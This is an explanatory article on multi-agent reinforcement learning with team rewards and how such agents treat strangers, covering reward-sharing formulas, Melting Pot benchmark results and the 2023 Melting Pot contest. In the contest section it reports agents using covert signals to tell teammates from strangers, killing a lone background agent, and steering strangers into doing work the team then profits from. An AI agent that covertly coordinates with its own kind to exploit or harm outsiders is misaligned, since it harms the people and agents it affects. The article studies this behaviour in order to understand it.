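# Whether agents trained on team rewards behave well toward outsiders and humans

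## What is a team reward, and what does it leave out?

A team reward, or shared reward, is a training signal that gives each agent in a defined group the sum or average of all the members' individual rewards. It is a standard tool of multi-agent reinforcement learning, a field of artificial intelligence in which several programs learn by trial and error in the same environment. It is appealing because an agent gains nothing by taking reward from a teammate.

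Agents trained on team rewards eventually meet others, such as a robot from another manufacturer, a person who has to work beside them, or a passer-by. An outsider is anyone the agents affect who did not train with them. Whether the agents behave well toward outsiders involves two questions that are easily confused: how well the agents fare among outsiders, and how well the outsiders fare.

### Learning from reward

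In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. It does this many thousands or millions of times, while a learning algorithm adjusts it so that actions followed by high reward become more frequent. The resulting rule, which maps the agent's observations to its actions, is its policy. More precisely, the algorithm tries to maximise the agent's expected return, which is the total of its future rewards, usually with distant rewards counting for somewhat less. The designer chooses the environment and the reward but doesn't specify the behaviour, which depends on both and on a good deal of chance.

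When several agents share an environment, each agent's reward depends on what the others do. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) sorts such settings by how the agents' rewards relate. In a cooperative setting, all agents receive the same reward. In a competitive setting, the rewards add up to zero, so one side's gain is the other's loss. In a mixed-motive setting, each agent has its own reward, and the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The mixed-motive case that matters most here is the social dilemma, in which each agent gains by defecting (taking the selfish option), but all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate.

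Agents usually train through self-play, practising with copies of themselves or with partners that learn alongside them. A well-known example is OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, where two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the system ran five copies of one neural network, one per hero. The network played against its latest version in 80% of training games and against older versions in the rest. After ten months it beat the reigning world champions.

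### The sharing formula

A Dota hero earns reward for things it does itself, such as collecting gold. Berner and colleagues wanted the heroes to play for the team, so they blended each hero's own reward with the team's average:

r_i′ = (1 − a) · r_i + a · (mean reward of the group)

Here r_i is the reward agent i earned, r_i′ is the reward the learning algorithm uses, and a ranges from 0 to 1. When a = 0, each agent is trained only on its own reward, and when a = 1, every member receives the same average, which is a full team reward. OpenAI called this parameter "team spirit".

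In a group of n members, the formula gives an agent's own reward a weight of 1 − a + a/n and each other member's reward a weight of a/n. It gives the rewards of everyone outside the group a weight of zero.

Whether a fully shared reward is a sum or an average doesn't change the best policy, because the sum is the average multiplied by the number of agents. The choice does matter when rewards are only partly shared. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) used the average in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, noting that if an agent's own reward is combined with the sum of everyone's, the sum outweighs it in a large enough group, and the agent in effect ignores its own interests.

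Berner and colleagues set *a* to 0.3 at first and raised it during training, because a fully shared reward is hard to learn from. Agents can't tell from a single team reward whose action earned it, a difficulty known as credit assignment. One consequence is the "lazy agent" problem. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with two football players who learn from the number of goals their team scores. If one becomes the better scorer, the team does worse than usual whenever the other shoots, so the weaker player learns to stop shooting and then has no way to improve. The paper's remedy is to learn a separate value for each agent, such that the values add up to the team's total.

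A shared reward can also teach an agent a fixed role. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) describes populations of like-minded agents on a shared reward in which a few members drop the ordinary task and do all the work that benefits the group. They keep doing it no matter how much the group's membership changes. Such an agent would presumably do this work for a freeloader as readily as for a teammate.

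### Sharing as an angle

Social psychologists describe how much a person weighs others' outcomes against their own as that person's social value orientation. McKee and colleagues brought the idea into reinforcement learning as an angle. Put an agent's own reward on the horizontal axis and the mean reward of everyone else on the vertical axis. The angle of the resulting point is

θ = arctan(mean reward of the others / own reward)

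An agent that aims at 0° is selfish, one that aims at 45° is "prosocial", and one that aims at 90° is altruistic. In their version the agent keeps its own reward and pays a penalty in proportion to the gap between the angle it aims at and the angle that actually occurs. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use a simpler form, which is easier to compare with a team reward:

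r_i′ = r_i · cos θ + (mean reward of the others) · sin θ

With two players and θ = 45°, the cosine and the sine are equal, so the agent in effect maximises the sum of the two rewards, which is full sharing. With more players, 45° is less than full sharing. A team average over five agents gives the other four together four times the weight of the agent's own reward, which corresponds to an angle of about 76°. At 45°, the agent gives the other four together only as much weight as it gives itself.

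Studies define "prosocial" differently. In studies built on Melting Pot, a suite of tests described below, the prosocial variant of an agent is one trained on the average reward of all players. In the work of McKee and colleagues it is an agent at 45°, which was only modestly prosocial in their five-player games. In one of these games, where apples grow back only if the players leave some on the tree, populations at 45° collected 666 points on average, compared with 588 for selfish populations and 1,553 for altruistic ones.

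### Whose reward goes into the mean

All these formulas contain an average over "the group" or "the others", and a designer has to decide who that is. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, make the choice explicit by splitting the reward into three parts:

r_i′ = ψ · (own reward) + φ · (mean of own team) + ω · (mean of all agents)

The three weights add up to 1. An agent with ω = 1 shares reward with everyone in the environment. An agent with φ = 1 shares reward only with its team, so what happens to anyone outside the team does not affect its reward.

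For OpenAI Five, Berner and colleagues subtracted the enemies' average reward from each hero's reward, because only one side can win at Dota. Lowering the enemies' reward was then worth as much as raising the team's own. People describe all three arrangements as training on shared reward, but an outsider's reward counts in favour of an action under the first, has no effect under the second and counts against it under the third.

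Agents that share all their rewards can earn less on average than agents that each keep part of their own. Radke, Larson and Brecht trained six agents in Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only while somebody spends time cleaning a river. When each agent's reward was the average of everyone's earnings (ω = 1), four agents cleaned and two picked apples, for an average reward of 230. When a fifth of each agent's reward came from its own earnings and the rest from the group average, two cleaned and four picked, and the average reward rose to 306. They suspect that full sharing did worse because of the credit assignment problem, which gets harder as more agents share rewards.

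"All agents" also means only the agents in training. When training stops, the reward usually stops too, and the policy runs unchanged. The average reward used in training never included a stranger the agent meets later, so whether the agent helps that stranger depends on whether habits formed with familiar partners carry over.

### Outsiders, and what counts as treating them well

Outsiders differ in what they want and in what they are:

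- A stranger may have the same goal as the team, like a warehouse robot of another make that joins a fleet for one shift.
- A stranger may have a goal of its own that partly agrees with the team's and partly conflicts with it, like a rival company's self-driving car at a junction.
- A rival team wants the opposite of what the team wants.
- A human partner works or plays with the agents directly.
- A human bystander takes no part in the task but lives with its effects, like a pedestrian.

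The human cases overlap with the others, because a person may or may not share the agents' goal. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) trained agents in self-play on a coin-collecting game, then paired them with people who earned real money for their own points. Under the standard rules, a player who took a coin of the other player's colour gained 1 point and took 2 from the other player. Each person was therefore a partner with separate interests, which is a much more demanding test of an agent's conduct than a partner who shares its goal.

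*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) starts with the example of a car maker that cannot know whether its self-driving cars will be most of the traffic or a small minority among human drivers and competitors' vehicles. Its test suite places the agents being evaluated, called focal agents, among unfamiliar background agents in a game the focal agents already know. The focal return is the average reward of the focal agents, the background return is the average reward of the background agents, and the joint return is the average over all agents.

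Leibo and colleagues used the focal return as their main score, and their finding that maximising collective reward often makes policies less robust with unfamiliar agents is based on it. They suggested the background return as a secondary measure because harm to the background agents may hint at harm to people, and because a team's side effects can harm the wider population without harming the team. The choice of measure matters because an agent exploited by the background agents scores badly on the focal return but may score very well on the background return.

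### Two small examples

Take the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs that Madhushani and colleagues use. If both players cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. A selfish player defects, since 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. Now pay the agent the pair's sum instead:

| The other player | Agent cooperates | Agent defects |
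|---|---|---|
| cooperates | 3 + 3 = 6 | 5 + 0 = 5 |
| defects | 0 + 5 = 5 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

Cooperation is now the better move in both rows, so the agent always cooperates. This works perfectly with a partner on the same reward, but a selfish outsider can defect in every round and collect 5 while the agent collects nothing. Peysakhovich and Lerer give the same warning about prosocial agents in social dilemmas. On the three measures, cooperating with this outsider instead of defecting lowers the agent's own return from 1 to 0, raises the outsider's return from 1 to 5, and raises the joint return from 2 to 5. This is good behaviour if only the joint return counts, though whoever bears the agent's losses may disagree.

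In a single round between the pair, partial sharing under this formula can reward the opposite of reciprocity. Against a cooperator, cooperating yields 3 and defecting yields 5 − 2.5a, so cooperating is better only if a is above 0.8. Against a defector, cooperating yields 2.5a and defecting yields 1, so cooperating is better once a is above 0.4. An agent with a = 0.6 therefore does best to defect against a cooperator and cooperate with a defector.

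In the second example the trouble falls on the outsider. A and B are a team, C is not, and the team can either share some resource with C or shut C out:

| | A | B | C | Team's sum | Sum over all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Exclude | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

If A and B are rewarded for their team's total, they exclude C, because the team gets 8 points that way and only 6 by sharing. They share if the reward is the total for all three agents, which is 9 with sharing and 8 without. A and B exclude C in the first case because the team reward leaves out the three points C would get from sharing, not because anyone designed them to dislike C.

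Suppose A and B each receive a mixture of the team's mean reward and the mean of all three agents' rewards, with weight ω on the latter. Sharing gives them 3 for any ω, while excluding C gives them 4 − (4/3)ω. Sharing gives the higher reward only when ω exceeds three quarters, so in this case a small weight on the whole population's mean still leaves A and B better off excluding C.

Subtracting the outsider's reward, as in Dota, is worse than leaving it out. A third option might give A and B 2 each and C nothing. A plain team reward ranks this below sharing, because the team averages 2 instead of 3. Subtracting C's reward reverses the ranking, since the third option then scores 2 and sharing scores 0. The team would now give up one point per member to take three from C.

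These sums show which behavior the reward favors, but agents don't always learn that behavior. In *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* (Radke, Larson and Brecht, 2022), 30 agents in five teams of six played a prisoner's dilemma in random pairs. Cooperating lowered an agent's own payoff by c and raised its counterpart's by b. If an agent rewarded with its team's average cannot tell who its counterpart is, a single round rewards cooperation only when the chance of meeting a teammate is at least 2c/(b + c). The experiment did not meet that condition, and the agents could see which team they faced anyway, so defecting against other teams earned more reward. With c = 1 and b = 2, the agents did defect against other teams and cooperated within their own, but with b = 5 they cooperated with everyone.

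That is encouraging, but it is hard to know how much to conclude from it. In their paper on credo, the same researchers guess that averaging rewards across the team made them steadier and that success with teammates reinforced cooperation in general. The other teams were also present throughout training, so they were not strangers to the agents, even though the team reward left them out.

### What training never tests

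A team reward can leave someone out by not counting their welfare. Counting it doesn't solve the problem if they never appear in training. A learning algorithm compares policies by the reward they earn with the partners present, so it doesn't select for how the agent would treat anyone absent from training.

In the first example, two agents trained on the pair's sum soon settle into cooperating with each other, and after that they rarely encounter the bottom row of the table, in which the other player defects. What either agent would do in the twentieth round against a persistent defector then depends largely on how its network happens to generalise. This matters because steady cooperation need not be the best policy, even for an agent rewarded only on the sum. One of the test partners that Madhushani and colleagues use defects until the agent defects on it, and from then on copies the agent's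 last move. Punishing this partner loses the pair 3 points once (2 instead of 5) but gains them 1 point in every later round of mutual cooperation (6 instead of 5). Over a long game, a little retaliation therefore increases the shared reward, but an agent that has practised only with cooperators has had no chance to learn this.

Leibo and colleagues say that agents will do well among strangers only if self-play has already explored behaviour similar to the strangers'. Where it has not, Madhushani and colleagues expect agents with a common goal to coordinate badly, agents in a contest to be exploited, and agents with mixed motives to miss the chance to cooperate.

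Self-play can expose agents to a wide range of situations when its designers work at it. Berner and colleagues varied the heroes and their equipment at random, kept old versions of the network as opponents, and then opened the system to the public to see whether unusual play would make it fail. The system won 99.4% of 7,257 games, and 29 teams beat it. But the win rate measures only the agents' own success. Dota gives players no opportunity to treat the other side well, so it provides no evidence of how the agents would treat outsiders whose welfare anyone wants to protect.

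A team reward also doesn't specify which convention to follow, and often several work equally well. A convention is a way of coordinating that works only if the partner follows it too, such as driving on the left or driving on the right. Suppose two agents repeatedly meet head-on, and each gets 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. Both conventions earn the full reward, so the agents settle on whichever one their early random moves favour. Self-play won't reveal that an agent fails with partners who learned the other convention, because partners who learned together always match.

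Cross-play tests, which pair agents from separate training runs, do expose it. In the driving example, if each pair settles on a side by chance, two agents from different pairs will collide half the time, although each has a perfect record with its own partner. Zero-shot coordination aims to make such pairings succeed without any practice together. The broader task is called ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent must join teammates it did not train with and cannot agree on a plan with in advance.

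## Do agents trained on shared reward cooperate with strangers in social dilemmas?

Agents trained on a shared reward often cooperate with strangers, though usually to their own disadvantage. The broadest test is Melting Pot, which Leibo and colleagues released in 2021. In it, agents trained on a shared reward earned less among strangers than agents trained on individual rewards did, but the strangers usually earned more alongside them.

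### How Melting Pot works

A Melting Pot test starts from a substrate, which is the map, the objects on it, and the rules for movement and rewards, but not the players. Most substrates in the 2021 version have room for about eight players. Each player sees only the squares near it and must learn the rules by playing. Researchers may train their agents on a substrate for as long as they like, by any method.

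The agents then join a background population of other agents, which the Melting Pot team trained in advance and nobody may train against. A substrate combined with a background population is called a scenario. The agents under test no longer learn at this stage, but they can still react to what they saw earlier in the same episode, which typically lasts 1,000 steps.

To give background agents definite habits, Leibo and colleagues trained many of them with rewards for particular events in the game instead of for its ordinary goal. Where that wasn't enough, they trained several simple behaviours and chained them together with hand-written rules. Clean Up, Melting Pot's version of the river-cleaning game, has a bot that cleans only if other players are cleaning.

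Scenarios mix the agents under test with strangers in different proportions. In resident mode, the agents under test are the majority, which shows whether their cooperation survives a few newcomers. In visitor mode, the strangers are the majority, and an agent under test often has to notice how they do things and fit in.

Another test, called universalization, fills every place in the game with copies of one agent from the trained group instead of adding strangers. It shows what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent. In one chemistry game, a group of agents averaged 238 points together, but copies of a single member averaged 1.5. Some of the agents had learned specialised jobs and relied on others to do the rest.

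The main score is the focal return, put on a scale from 0 to 1:

score = (focal return − lowest return) / (highest return − lowest return)

The lowest return usually comes from an agent that acts at random, and the highest from an "exploiter", which trains directly against that scenario's strangers for up to a billion steps, purely for its own reward. A score near 1 therefore means that the agents did about as well for themselves as one that had practised on those strangers, not that they treated the strangers well. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analysed entries to the 2023 Melting Pot contest and found that the top performers tended to do well in scenarios that call for no prosocial ability, and that some lower-scoring agents were better cooperators.

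### What the agents earned and what the strangers earned

The 2021 experiment covered 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. Leibo and colleagues used three learning algorithms: the well-established A3C, the then fairly new V-MPO, and OPRE, which was designed for games with several agents. They trained a selfish version of each algorithm on each agent's own reward and a prosocial version on the average of all players' rewards. They left out the prosocial version in zero-sum games because the average there is always zero. Every agent trained for a billion steps.

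The prosocial variants earned less overall than the selfish agents, but strangers earned more when playing with them. The researchers calculated the strangers' earnings, called the background return, only for scenarios in which strangers made up at least half the players, so this result provides little evidence about how a large prosocial group affects one or two newcomers.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how both results can hold at once. In Melting Pot's version, eight players walk around collecting "cooperate" and "defect" tokens. When one player zaps another with a beam, both receive a payoff from the usual prisoner's dilemma table, according to the tokens they hold. These are the average returns of the A3C agents under test:

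| Company | Selfish agents | Prosocial agents |
|---|---|---|
| The agents they trained with | 7.1 | 20.0 |
| Copies of one agent | 7.1 | 19.1 |
| Six agents joined by two strangers who always cooperate | 10.7 | 13.7 |
| Six agents joined by two strangers who defect | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| One agent among seven strangers who always cooperate | 30.9 | 5.7 |
| One agent among seven strangers who cooperate until provoked | 52.3 | 8.7 |

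When playing only with each other, the prosocial agents earned nearly three times as much as the selfish ones. Two defectors in a group of eight were enough to eliminate that advantage, as we would expect from the small example of the pair rewarded on the sum of their payoffs.

The widest gaps come from the two scenarios in which a lone agent visits cooperative strangers. A low score here may be a sign of good conduct, because an agent that declines to take advantage of the strangers loses points. In their notes on the scenario with unconditional cooperators, Leibo and colleagues say that a rational visitor's objective is to exploit the cooperators, and the selfish agents did this quite well. Scenarios like this pull down the prosocial average.

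Generosity can't be the whole explanation, however. A cooperator among other cooperators should do about as well as it does with its training partners, provided it meets them as often. The prosocial agents scored 20.0 with their training partners but 5.7 among unfamiliar cooperators. They also scored only 8.7 among strangers who punish defection, even though a steady cooperator gives those strangers nothing to punish. The prosocial agents may not have sought out enough encounters. In training, an agent rewarded with the group's average gets as much when two others trade as when it trades itself, so it has less reason to look for a partner.

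The stag hunt raises the same doubt. In this game, two players earn the most if both hunt the stag, but a player who hunts it alone gets little or nothing. Hunting a hare brings a modest but safe reward. In training, the prosocial A3C agents did almost as well as the selfish ones, earning 26.0 points compared with 29.8. With strangers who hunted hares, the prosocial agents earned 6.6 points, while the selfish agents earned 28.6.

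Leibo and colleagues attribute this to self-play. The prosocial agents had trained with each other and learned only cooperative strategies, so defectors could exploit them. The researchers give the same explanation for a similar result in Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which players gain by making matching choices but disagree about which match they prefer. In that game, selfish and prosocial A3C agents earned similar rewards in training (10.8 and 10.2), but in one test scenario the selfish agents earned 8.3 and the prosocial ones 1.9.

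This account fits the hare hunters only loosely, since in the textbook stag hunt a hare hunter gains nothing from the other player's failure. It doesn't fit the scenario with stag hunters at all, because those strangers cooperated and prosocial agents still earned only 20.9, compared with 34.2 for selfish agents. The prosocial agents seem to have been poor at playing with unfamiliar partners in general, not just too trusting of uncooperative ones.

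The number of strangers matters too. In the open version of Commons Harvest, a game where apples grow back only if players leave some, prosocial V-MPO agents scored an average of 65.7 when playing among themselves, while selfish agents scored 16.3. With two greedy strangers present, the prosocial agents still scored higher than the selfish ones (24.5 to 16.2). With six, they scored lower (13.4 to 15.9).

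Leibo and colleagues find it unsurprising that strangers gained from the prosocial agents, because training had rewarded those agents for other players' earnings. But these strangers' earnings were never part of that reward, so the habit of benefiting others must have carried over to new players. The gains are also measured against play with selfish agents, which took a good deal from the strangers, so some of the benefit may just be the absence of exploitation.

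### Where the pattern breaks

In Clean Up, prosocial training helped the agents themselves. Leibo and colleagues report that only the prosocial variants learned policies significantly better than random. During training, all three kinds of selfish agent earned nothing because too few of them cleaned, while prosocial V-MPO agents earned an average of 189.

The scores among strangers are less one-sided. In one scenario, selfish OPRE agents earned 331, while prosocial ones earned 291. Selfish OPRE agents earned nothing when left to themselves, so the strangers had presumably done most of the cleaning. An agent can therefore score well by free riding on strangers who cooperate.

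In Chemistry and Collaborative Cooking, strangers did not benefit from playing with prosocial agents. Sharing a reward gives an agent a reason to help, but an agent that hasn't learned the task is still a poor partner. The Chemistry games require players to carry molecules to keep reactions going, and prosocial agents did not learn to do this well. In Metabolic Cycles, one version of the game, selfish OPRE agents averaged 238 in training, while prosocial ones averaged 5. In Collaborative Cooking, where players prepare dishes together, neither selfish nor prosocial agents did better than random in training.

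Training can even make agents do worse with strangers than they would by acting at random. In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) repeated the tests on a larger suite and found a set of cooking scenarios in which the random agent outscored every trained one. The strangers were competent cooks, and the random agent mostly stayed out of their way, while the trained agents interfered.

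In Chicken, a game in which both players do worst if both defect, prosocial agents greatly increased the strangers' average return but made the strangers' earnings somewhat less equal. Leibo and colleagues measured equality as one minus the Gini coefficient, so 1 means all strangers earned the same and 0 means one earned everything. They attribute the drop in equality to a shortage of prosocial agents, because some strangers found one to partner with or exploit and others did not. In most other games, prosocial agents did not increase inequality.

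Average rewards can hide unequal outcomes even among agents that trained together. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, found that the most productive groups often left one member with almost nothing. They note that agents can rarely observe others' rewards outside simulations, so theirs learn to predict their own reward and use that prediction to estimate others' rewards from what they see them do. In Clean Up, inequality-averse agents using these estimates produced more than agents with access to the true rewards, and the worst-off agent earned more than twice as much. All of these agents had trained together, so the experiment doesn't show how they would treat a stranger.

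### The 2022 results

The second version of Melting Pot has more than 50 substrates and more than 250 scenarios. Agapiou and colleagues used an updated A3C, renamed ACB, and trained each algorithm three times on every substrate. As in the first version, prosocial agents scored lower overall, but only they learned to do significantly better than random in Clean Up.

Other results changed. Prosocial agents now did best in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and two versions of Commons Harvest. A year earlier, the stag hunt had been one of the standard examples of their weakness. ACB also moved from last to first among the algorithms, which the researchers attribute mainly to an added component that keeps rewards of very different sizes on a common scale. They had also changed the hardware and training settings and added new scenarios. Any of these changes might explain the reversal in the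 stag hunt, so the 2021 stag hunt results are a poor basis for a general claim about shared reward.

The results for Coins need to be read with even more care. In this game, taking the other player's coins hurts that player more than it benefits the taker. Agapiou and colleagues watched the agents play and found that none had learned to cooperate, even though their normalised scores looked excellent.

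The scale created this false impression. Random players set the bottom of it, and they keep taking each other's coins and end up with large negative returns, so other agents look good by comparison. Suppose a random agent gets −100, mutual defection gives 0 and the best agent gets 20. Agents that always defect then score 100/120, or 0.83, even though they never cooperate. Scores are also distorted in scenarios where even the exploiter did no better than random, including one in Clean Up, because the top of the scale is then far too low.

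### How much of the deficit comes from sharing the reward?

Both Melting Pot papers suggest that prosocial agents score lower partly because of the difficulty of credit assignment (working out whose action earned the shared reward) and the lazy agent problem (an agent learns to do little because its teammates earn the reward). These would be problems with the learning process, and they would affect the agents as much with familiar partners as with strangers.

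In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) rebuilt nine games, most of them from Melting Pot, to run at least 50 times faster, and trained agents with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Shared reward beat individual reward in all nine, with average returns of 164 against 39 in Coins, 420 against 67 in open Commons Harvest, and 970 against 0 in Clean Up. So the failure in Coins three years earlier was not an inherent limit of shared reward.

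They also tried partial sharing, in which another player's reward counts for a quarter, a half or three quarters as much as the agent's own. In Clean Up, counting it half as much raised the average return from 970 to 1,780, which suggests that credit assignment is a serious problem in that game. But in seven of the nine games, full sharing came within 5% of the best result. Melting Pot's prosocial variants used full sharing and might have done better in some games with partial sharing.

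Credit assignment can't explain the 2021 prisoner's dilemma results, because the prosocial agents learned to cooperate with each other very well and their rewards collapsed only when they played with different partners. Credit assignment is a much better explanation for their results in Chemistry, where they did badly from the start.

Guo and colleagues mainly scored their agents within the group that had trained together. To check that each game was a real social dilemma, they also mixed agents trained on shared reward with agents trained selfishly, in varying numbers. In open Commons Harvest, a single selfish agent severely reduced the others' returns. It took the last apples from a patch, so nothing grew back, while the shared-reward agents tended to hold back even more when it was present. In Clean Up, once at least three agents were cleaning the river, a selfish agent could earn more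 by not cleaning, and the shared-reward agents kept cleaning even though it contributed nothing.

Another weakness in the evidence is that the strangers in Melting Pot are bots with fixed habits that a designer chose, and they don't learn from how others treat them. In one version of Commons Harvest, the designers wanted trustworthy partners that would each guard one entrance to a shared room. They couldn't get agents to learn trust, so they penalised the bots in training for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the room. The bots then kept to their own side and looked like reliable partners. This is a clever way to build a test, but people and learning agents would respond differently if a partner took advantage of them.

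The averages also depend on which strangers the designers included. A suite with more unconditional cooperators to exploit would favour selfish agents, and one with more scenarios where agents must clean a river would favour prosocial ones. An overall ranking is therefore less informative than the results for individual cases.

None of these baselines was a serious attempt at a high score. Agapiou and colleagues tuned their algorithms on a limited set of substrates and describe the results as a rough indication of what standard methods can do. The 2021 experiment trained each version of each algorithm only once on each substrate, so some of the differences between them could be due to chance.

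### Newer comparisons

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) introduces a training method that accounts for how an agent's actions affect what others will do, and compares it with PPO on Melting Pot. The test placed five copies of an agent in open Commons Harvest with two exploitative strangers. PPO agents scored 0.94 when trained on their own reward and 0.39 when trained on summed rewards, while Advantage Alignment agents scored 1.63. Scores can exceed 1 because the exploiter's return sets the top of the scale. Each figure comes from the best of ten training runs, so typical agents may do worse.

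Shared reward did badly in this comparison, but in 2022 it had done best in the same game with a different learning algorithm and network. The 2021 figures for two and six greedy strangers also show how easily the ranking can change within one game.

The same work includes a negotiation game in which two agents divide items they value differently. The agents trained on summed rewards got high returns with each other, but they never learned to retaliate, and selfish agents exploited them. This closely matches the 2021 prisoner's dilemma results. The selfish agents had learned to play through ordinary training, so the weakness also appears against opponents other than Melting Pot's bots.

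Other researchers have built agents that adapt to their partners. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation*, compared four such methods on one test scenario from each of six Melting Pot games. Their own method scored highest in all six, with an average return of 233 in Clean Up (the next best had 152) and 14.6 in the stag hunt. When they removed the pool of varied partners from its training, its stag hunt return fell to 7.9. They did not compare shared with individual reward, but the drop supports the idea that much of the trouble with strangers comes from training with too few kinds of partner. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) likewise reports that agents trained with a mixed pool of partners learned to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's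 dilemma, while agents trained only against one other learner ended up defecting against each other.

A little evidence also comes from language models. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), copies of a small model trained on summed rewards cooperated with copies trained by Advantage Alignment in a game called Trust-and-Split. The Advantage Alignment copies cooperate with cooperators, though, so this pairing doesn't test what happens to the summed-reward models with less cooperative partners.

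The most recent models still struggle with these dilemmas. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models in new versions of Clean Up and Commons Harvest with hidden rules. The researchers did not train the models on a team reward; each agent saw only its own score and could not communicate with the others. When all the agents in a team used the same model, fewer of them generally did the cleaning as the trials went on. No team kept the apple trees alive for a full trial.

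Five different models then played together in the same game, which suggests what a cooperative agent faces among strangers. In the cleaning game, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning even after writing in its notes that another agent never did. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude Opus 5.5's. But Claude's own return was far lower than in its single-model team, and the models that cleaned least gained most.

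In the apple-picking game, the same model stopped limiting how many apples it picked. It wrote in its notes that any apples it left mostly went to others. The mixed team stripped the trees about as fast as the less cooperative models did on their own. Unlike cleaning the river, which one agent can do for all five, preserving the apples requires the other four to hold back too.

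## When do teams exploit those outside them?

The prosocial agents in Melting Pot trained on the average reward of all players, so in training they gained nothing by taking from another player. A team rewarded only for its own members' results can gain by taking from outsiders. Whether it does depends on the game, on whether its members can tell teammates from strangers, and on how they acquired their behaviour. The clearest cases of exploitation come from a contest in which people wrote some of the agents by hand.

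### The 2023 Melting Pot contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition that attracted more than 600 participants. Entrants submitted agents for four games, and the organisers tested them among unfamiliar agents. Two of the games were Clean Up, for seven players, and the prisoner's dilemma with tokens, for eight. In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 players plant and eat berries, which ripen faster when one colour dominates the field, but players differ in which colour they prefer. In Territory: Rooms, nine players claim walls by painting them. They can also break through walls and permanently remove rivals from the game by zapping them.

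Entrants could practise on 22 public scenarios. Twenty-three teams reached the final, where the organisers ran their agents 80 times on each of 51 held-out scenarios. The organisers ranked the teams by focal return, scaled so that a score above 1 meant beating the best baseline from *Melting Pot 2.0*. Eight teams scored above 1.

The organisers wanted to reward agents that achieve their goals "in ways that also promote social welfare", but their score averaged only the returns of each entrant's own agents, not those of the strangers. For the entrants, it was in effect a team reward. To promote social welfare, the organisers relied instead on picking scenarios in which an agent could do well for itself and for everyone. But even where an agent can do well by cooperating, it may do better by not cooperating.

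Teams with high focal returns often left the background agents with low returns. Trivedi and colleagues say that these teams coordinated well within their own group but failed to cooperate with anyone else. In one video, two focal agents kill the only background agent and then share the territory between them. The organisers describe this simply as anti-social behaviour, but it is unclear what kind of agent the victim was. In the public scenarios for Territory: Rooms, a lone background agent is either a bot that attacks or a bot that does nothing, and killing an attacker is partly self-defence.

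The organisers later concluded that using several measures of social welfare would have done more to prevent this behaviour. They also regretted averaging results across games, because the top two teams had won by excelling in a few games while doing very badly in others.

### Recognising teammates

Entries with hand-coded rules neglected strangers the most, and those trained by reinforcement learning neglected them less. Entrants' descriptions in the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* help to explain why. The contest did not allow agents to send each other messages, so several entrants devised signals their agents could make by moving or firing.

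The winning entry was entirely hand-coded. In Territory: Rooms, its agents begin each episode by turning and firing their painting beam in a fixed sequence, so any neighbour that doesn't do the same must be a stranger. Later, each agent fires the beam as a greeting when it and another player first see each other. There are only eight other players to greet, so a player that fires more than eight times must also be a stranger. When an agent can reach a stranger, it moves within zapping range while avoiding the squares the stranger could hit.

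Another example comes from Clean Up, in a scenario where the background agents start cleaning the river once they see a focal agent clean it. The focal agents first line up at set places so that they can recognise each other. They then get the background agents to start cleaning and switch to eating apples themselves. According to the appendix, the outcome is not necessarily anti-social, and a clean river does produce apples for everyone, but the background agents end up doing the cleaning.

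Some entrants who used learning wanted their agents to be selective in the same way but couldn't achieve it. One team, rookie, trained its agents on a team reward, the sum of their individual rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma, it wanted its agents to cooperate with each other, but to cooperate only weakly with strangers or defect against them. In Allelopathic Harvest, it planned to have teammates turn blue, an unpopular colour, to set themselves apart. The team had mixed up red and blue in its image processing, found the mistake on the last day, and did poorly in that game.

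Another team, MeltingTeam, also thought the ideal strategy in the prisoner's dilemma was to cooperate with its own agents and defect against everyone else. But it judged that telling its own agents from others using images was too hard, so it trained its agents to cooperate with everyone, including strangers. The agents received a reward of 3 for mutual cooperation and 0 for any other outcome.

This limits what we can learn from the contest about training on team rewards. In the worst cases a person, not a learning algorithm, worked out that strangers were worth exploiting and wrote rules for doing it. The organisers had assumed that learned agents would not exploit the difference between focal and background players, and had not allowed for hand-written agents. Their assumption is reasonable for plain self-play, where every player is a teammate, so an agent never meets strangers it could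 learn to recognise.

Human choices shaped the learned entries too. One gave its agents 1 point for killing any player in Territory: Rooms and 0.75 for capturing a wall. If those agents were brutal to strangers, the bonus for killing is a more obvious explanation than shared reward. The contest does show what behaviour a team objective leads to when somebody optimises it hard and the agents can recognise each other.

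### A second look at the scores

Tešić and colleagues used the contest data to estimate which prosocial abilities each entry had. The organisers had labelled every scenario with the kinds of cooperation it called for, such as reciprocity or following a local convention. Tešić and colleagues kept seven of the 16 labels, dropping duplicates and any that were not associated with lower scores.

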